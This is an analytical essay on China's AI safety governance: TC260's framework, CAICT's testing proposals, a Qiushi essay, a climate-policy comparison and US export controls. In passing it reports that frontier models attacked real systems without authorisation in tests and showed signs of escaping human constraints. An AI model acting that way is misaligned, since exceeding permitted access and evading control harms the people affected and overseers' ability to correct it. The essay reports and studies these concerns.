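In two years, TC260 went from describing a distant possibility to describing behaviour that developers had already reported. But its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls innovation and development the "first priority", and its opening principles commit only to studying shared norms on catastrophic risks. The framework is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that annual updates let the regulator keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

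The scientists do have a way to influence this process, because Zhou chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Standards that begin as advice can still affect companies in China, as the tests for chatbots did.

Hu Naying, deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, has proposed measures that could delay frontier models. She wrote in a Xinhua newspaper that highly autonomous models should face stronger independent testing before release and fresh assessments after major updates (Hu 2026, *AI越界警示*). She also wants companies to report incidents and take clear responsibility for high-risk training. Her institute had found that some frontier models attacked real systems without authorisation under certain test conditions. A year earlier, a think tank that was probably CAICT had ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low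 priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Opinion inside the institute may therefore have shifted, most likely because of the models' behaviour in these tests.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi published the strongest warning about AI to have appeared in a Party outlet of its rank. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan, probably a pen name, wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also wrote that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflicted with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

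The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan also discusses deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, but introduces the threat to survival as more alarming. The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants governments to leave industry "reasonable" room for trials, set safety red lines and keep AI under human control. Countries should begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Qing Yuan does not propose slowing AI development or explain how red lines would stop an intelligence explosion that had already begun.

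Readers disagree about what the essay means. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the key term, *zhineng baofa*, as a looser "burst" of intelligence, which need not mean AI that rapidly improves itself. But the essay also mentions unexpected goals and human survival, which makes rapid self-improvement the more natural reading.

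Qiushi's website repeated the passage on 27 November, so evidently no one had told the editors to drop it. This shows that the idea is acceptable inside the Party, but an article by an unidentified writer cannot commit the government to anything.

The essay may also have had a diplomatic purpose. Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days after it appeared. Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting adds little detail.

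### The climate comparison

Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology, offers a hopeful precedent in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026). China joined the UN's climate science panel when the panel was founded in 1988 but resisted binding limits on emissions for years. Its power stations could not meet its factories' demand for electricity, and its leaders thought rich countries should cut emissions first. Some commentators called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back.

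Chan traces the change to a study in which twelve government agencies spent four years examining how global warming would affect China. The study, published in 2006, concluded that climate change already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 the government made clean technology central to its Five-Year Plan, and public climate denial soon faded, possibly in part because of censorship. Chan thinks the same shift from foreign demand to domestic priority could happen with AI, even if Chinese officials never come to expect superintelligence soon.

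The comparison is less comforting because China was slow to act on climate change. It took 18 years to get from joining the panel to publishing the study, and another five to put clean technology at the centre of its plans. On AI, TC260 first described a loss-of-control scenario in 2024. In 2007, a year after the climate study came out, Hu Jintao was still telling rich countries to cut emissions first. Chinese leaders can therefore believe in a danger and still refuse limits that foreigners propose, which may explain Beijing's rejection of Amodei's call for a slowdown.

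China also had a lot to gain from clean energy, because it could import less oil and sell solar panels and batteries abroad. Chan replies that energy security cannot explain why China is moving away from coal, which it has in abundance. That is a fair point, although smog gave the government another reason to reduce coal use. Slowing frontier AI would neither create a comparable industry nor clean the air. The precedent is more promising for defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, because that would help Chinese companies and the security services whatever happened with superintelligence.

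If several Chinese ministries jointly studied how an AI accident could damage China, that would be a sign that the same change had begun.

### When safety and development conflict

Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, doubts that the safety scientists can win a serious dispute. In her account, Chinese officials mostly argue about control and speed, rather than safety and speed as Americans do. The security agencies worry that AI could weaken the Party's hold on information, and the economic agencies want companies to adopt it quickly. People who worry about frontier risks have far less authority than either group. Chinese developers also have more reason to fear that a model will give a politically forbidden answer than that it will cause a distant catastrophe.

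The record mostly supports her. When officials finalized their rules on AI companions, they dropped requirements that companies would have found hard to meet (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law added no new duties for companies, and a standard on responding to AI emergencies barely mentions frontier risks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*).

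Even officials who take loss of control seriously may conclude that others should change. After the attack on Hugging Face, Zhong Yan wrote on Qiushi's website that more and more people considered the danger real (*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, 2026). He blamed the incident on America's light regulation and said that refusing to develop AI was not an option. But he asked the world's leading companies to proceed cautiously, which would constrain American companies the most.

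Beijing does not always put development first. Its rules on AI companions, even after they were softened, led Alibaba and Tencent to close their companion services. But those rules were meant to protect children and lonely adults from an entertainment product. Nobody has yet persuaded Beijing to hold back a model that could help Chinese factories or the armed forces.

### Whether American pressure makes this group weaker

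American pressure could weaken China's safety scientists by making safety look like containment. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates the best direct evidence, a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that went viral in September 2026. Liu expected AI to match his own programming within a year. He kept working because he thought other companies would build the same models even if he stopped, and wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Anthropic's support for export controls makes its warnings about AI easy to mistake for a tactic. But one post cannot show how common Liu's view is. He was also describing competition among companies, which would not end if Washington relaxed its controls.

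Official documents also link AI safety to foreign export controls. TC260 lists the controls as a safety risk because they can cut off chips and software, and Qing Yuan blames them for damaging trust and obstructing joint risk assessments. These complaints help officials explain why China will not accept foreign limits, but Beijing would have other reasons to refuse.

The controls may also take resources away from safety. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that limited computing power left laboratories with less for safety testing. That is probably true, but they also found that laboratories treated safety mainly as a matter of complying with rules. Without the controls, laboratories would probably use most of the extra chips to train larger models and serve more customers.

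Chinese leaders' confidence may also affect how strictly they regulate AI. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Beijing has moved back and forth between controlling AI and promoting growth as its view of China's technological and economic position has changed. If leaders regulate more when they feel strong, export controls that make them feel behind would help opponents of safety rules. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 came before the Politburo's warnings that April and the tougher second edition of the framework. That sequence fits this account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that AI was becoming more dangerous.

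Other evidence suggests that American pressure has not discredited Chinese concern about AI. TC260 strengthened its warnings in 2025 and 2026 while the main chip controls remained in force. Duff found that one popular Chinese account described Amodei as "gentle and elegant" while summarising an essay that called the Communist Party a threat. Chinese readers can evidently take a warning seriously without trusting the person who gives it. Pressure seems to damage American proposals for limits more than it damages Chinese concern about AI.

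Washington's attitude to safety may matter as much as its pressure on China. CnAISDA was founded after the British and American governments had set up their institutes, and it is useful to Beijing in large part because it has foreign counterparts to meet. The Trump administration renamed the American institute and steered it away from safety, and Singer and colleagues name that institute's uncertain future as one of CnAISDA's main difficulties. If the United States tested its models rigorously and sent experts to talk to their Chinese colleagues, people like Yao and Zhou would have a stronger case at home, even if Washington kept its chip controls.
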